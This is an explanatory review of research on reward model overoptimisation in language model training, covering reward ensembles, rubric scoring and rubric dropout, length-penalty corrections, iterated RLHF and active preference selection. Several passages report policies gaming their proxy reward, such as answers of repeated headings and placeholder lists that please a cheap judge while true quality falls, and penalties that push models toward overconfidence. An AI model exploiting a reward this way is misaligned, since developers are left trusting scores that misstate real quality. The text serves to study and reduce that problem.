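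In a test on school maths problems with known answers, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and up to five reward models were used to choose one. Averaging the scores of all five picked a correct solution for 10 per cent of the 120 test problems, compared with about 7 per cent for a single reward model on average. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, so averaging closed only about a tenth of the gap between a single reward model and a perfect choice. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores did measurably better than averaging.

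*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for large ensembles of reward models with no shared bias, training on the average reward converges to the policy that the true reward would give. If the models share a bias, training converges to the policy for the biased average.

Using models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school maths from the average judgement of itself and three frozen language models from other families. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

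### Scoring against a rubric

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice. They write a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the proxy easy to inspect, but a model can still satisfy a fixed list in many ways. Criteria such as clear organisation recur across prompts, so a model can learn one template that earns those points wherever they appear.

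*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with two judges. A cheap language model provided the reward for training a policy with 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another developer, about 20 times as expensive, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. On the medical task, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On a science task, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

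The stronger judge is also a language model and makes its own mistakes. A constant bias in either judge could explain a gap between the two curves, but not why one falls as the other rises. Yang and colleagues also found that the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Their remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric, typically 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria, at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because the training algorithm compares them with one another. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

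On average this doesn't change the ranking of answers, but it makes some leads less reliable than others. One answer might lead its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Tricks that satisfy one criterion therefore earn a noisier reward than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have established it as the cause.

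Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical task and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on the science task. The peaks hardly differed, at 31.2 and 31.5 per cent on the medical task, so the method mainly slows the decline. A developer who could run the stronger judge throughout training might do nearly as well by stopping at the peak. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, as was a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the answers differ most.

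Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this version did better on both tasks at every model size. The same language model still marks every criterion, so dropping criteria doesn't correct errors in how that model reads answers. With half the criteria dropped, the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected 37 per cent of all medical criteria, compared with 40 per cent without dropout.

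### Correcting one bias at a time

When developers notice that a reward model favours long answers, they often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) show that this can shift the optimisation to another fault. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model using a standard reward model and three length-penalty settings, one of which was zero, with four runs at each setting.

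The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Accuracy fell from 56 to 41 per cent on open trivia questions but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Brevity itself could also explain some of the lost accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of overconfidence.

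This result follows from the fact that many rewards can fit the same comparisons. Suppose that every flight with a night-time transfer in Alice's comparisons is also a red-eye and belongs to the small airline. She objects only to the transfer, which she would pay 3 dollars to avoid. The comparisons show that the penalties for the three features add up to 3 dollars, but not how large each one is. An engineer notices that the assistant avoids red-eyes for no good reason and refits the reward with that penalty held at zero. The other two penalties must now add up to 3 dollars, so the assistant may start to avoid the small airline instead. The correction rules out some of the wrong rewards, but others still fit the comparisons perfectly.

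Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection of responses can reliably detect this, even if the tester knows the true reward of each response. They construct four cases that have the same test data, reward model and correction, and differ only in the policy at the start of training. In one case the correction works, in another it works but increases reliance on another irrelevant feature, in a third it replaces one bias with another without any gain in true reward, and in the last it overshoots and lowers the true reward. Every score based on the test data is therefore the same in all four cases.

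The remedy is to test the correction on the responses that training produces. The developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, then compares their true quality and their averages on every feature that a policy might exploit instead. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting models. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, none had enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without creating another. Their own check covers only the features the developer chooses to track.

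They also found that features are often linked in ways a developer wouldn't guess. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that sided with the person were on average 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore make a model more sycophantic, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

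Comparisons that break such links would address the cause more directly. A developer could ask people to compare two answers that say the same thing at different lengths, or ask Alice about two flights that differ only in the airline. As with the earlier check for gaps in training, someone first has to suspect the right feature. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data can't establish which features cause a preference without further assumptions.

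### Fresh comparisons on current outputs

Another approach is to let the language model show where the reward model is untested. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the following loop:

1. The current language model writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A judge picks the better response in each pair.
3. The developers train a new reward model on the comparisons.
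4. They train the language model on the new reward model and return to step 1.

Collecting comparisons in rounds resembles the process in which an engineer adds each environment that exposes a fault and revises the proxy reward. Each round's comparisons cover the kind of text the language model has just learned to write, so text that exploits the reward model in one round becomes training data in the next.

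Over four rounds, the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences and overoptimisation decreased. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest or a fixed-size sample. Gains shrank after the third round for most versions, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the model could improve. Versions that built on the previous round's model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

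The judgements again came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the language model had only 410 million. Using real people would cost more per round and also pass on any mistakes they consistently make.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers can also try to get more information from each comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts with candidate responses from 30 language models. For each batch of prompts, a reward model estimates a score for every response and the uncertainty of that score, and a selection rule picks two responses per prompt. A language model then judges each pair, and the reward model trains on all the judgements so far.

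The two new rules look for pairs of responses that may differ greatly in quality. One draws two random sets of plausible scores, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other. The other picks the pair with the largest plausible difference. With these rules, the pipeline matched or beat fixed methods of collecting comparisons, using as little as a sixth of the data. The rules also did better than one that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is closer to choosing queries by information gain. Here the language model also trains on the comparisons, and it seems to learn more from pairs that differ clearly in quality.

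*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found that active selection gained little over random choice at equal budgets. It tested a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons of its own recent responses. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by an ensemble's disagreement also failed to beat random choice. These two results don't contradict Melikidze and colleagues outright, because the candidates in that study came from 30 models of very different quality, which gives a selection rule more to choose from. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) provides a guarantee on how many comparisons an active method needs for a given problem.

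A selection rule based on disagreement also can't detect an error that all the ensemble members share. Melikidze and colleagues estimate uncertainty from several small networks on top of one frozen language model. If that model represents two features as one, all the small networks share the error, and the uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect it.

### Which assumptions survive at this scale

The Boltzmann model of choice carries over almost unchanged, and language models remove one source of ambiguity. Hahami and colleagues point out that adding a word to a response has only one possible result, which rules out reward functions that differ only in how they distribute value among an action's possible outcomes. If people chose according to the Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons would determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt, but in practice the comparisons cover only a tiny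 part of what a language model can write.

The explicit posterior used in Lavaland doesn't carry over to learned reward models. Its candidates came from a broad prior, so some of them penalised lava. Five reward models trained with different seeds sample only what one training procedure produces, a much narrower set than all the rewards that fit the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of such ensembles differ mainly on close calls between familiar responses, and that far from the training data they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

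Hahami and colleagues note that an ordinary reward model gives no measure of its uncertainty, and that cautious scoring helps only if the measure developers add tracks real errors. Standard training data make this harder, because a preference held with 51 per cent confidence gets the same label as one held with 99 per cent. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping these confidence levels in the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate uncertainty and finds that the best one varies from case to case. It deliberately doesn't train policies, so it doesn't show whether better estimates would reduce overoptimisation.

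With a language model, each planning run in inverse reward design would be a full training run. Developers therefore take the lowest reward model score for each response separately, and that score may come from a different model each time. This is the more pessimistic of the two worst-case rules used in Lavaland.

The weakest assumption is that labelling mistakes are independent. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and collecting more comparisons averages out that kind of noise. But if the people or models judging the responses consistently favour confident answers, a reward model trained on more comparisons only learns that preference more precisely.

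Checking against outside evidence still works in principle, but it can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a guaranteed bound on the shared error using two independent measures of quality. On the maths problems, 80 pairs of solutions were far too few for a useful bound, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed. Outside such tasks, even one trustworthy measure is hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families produced rankings with a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
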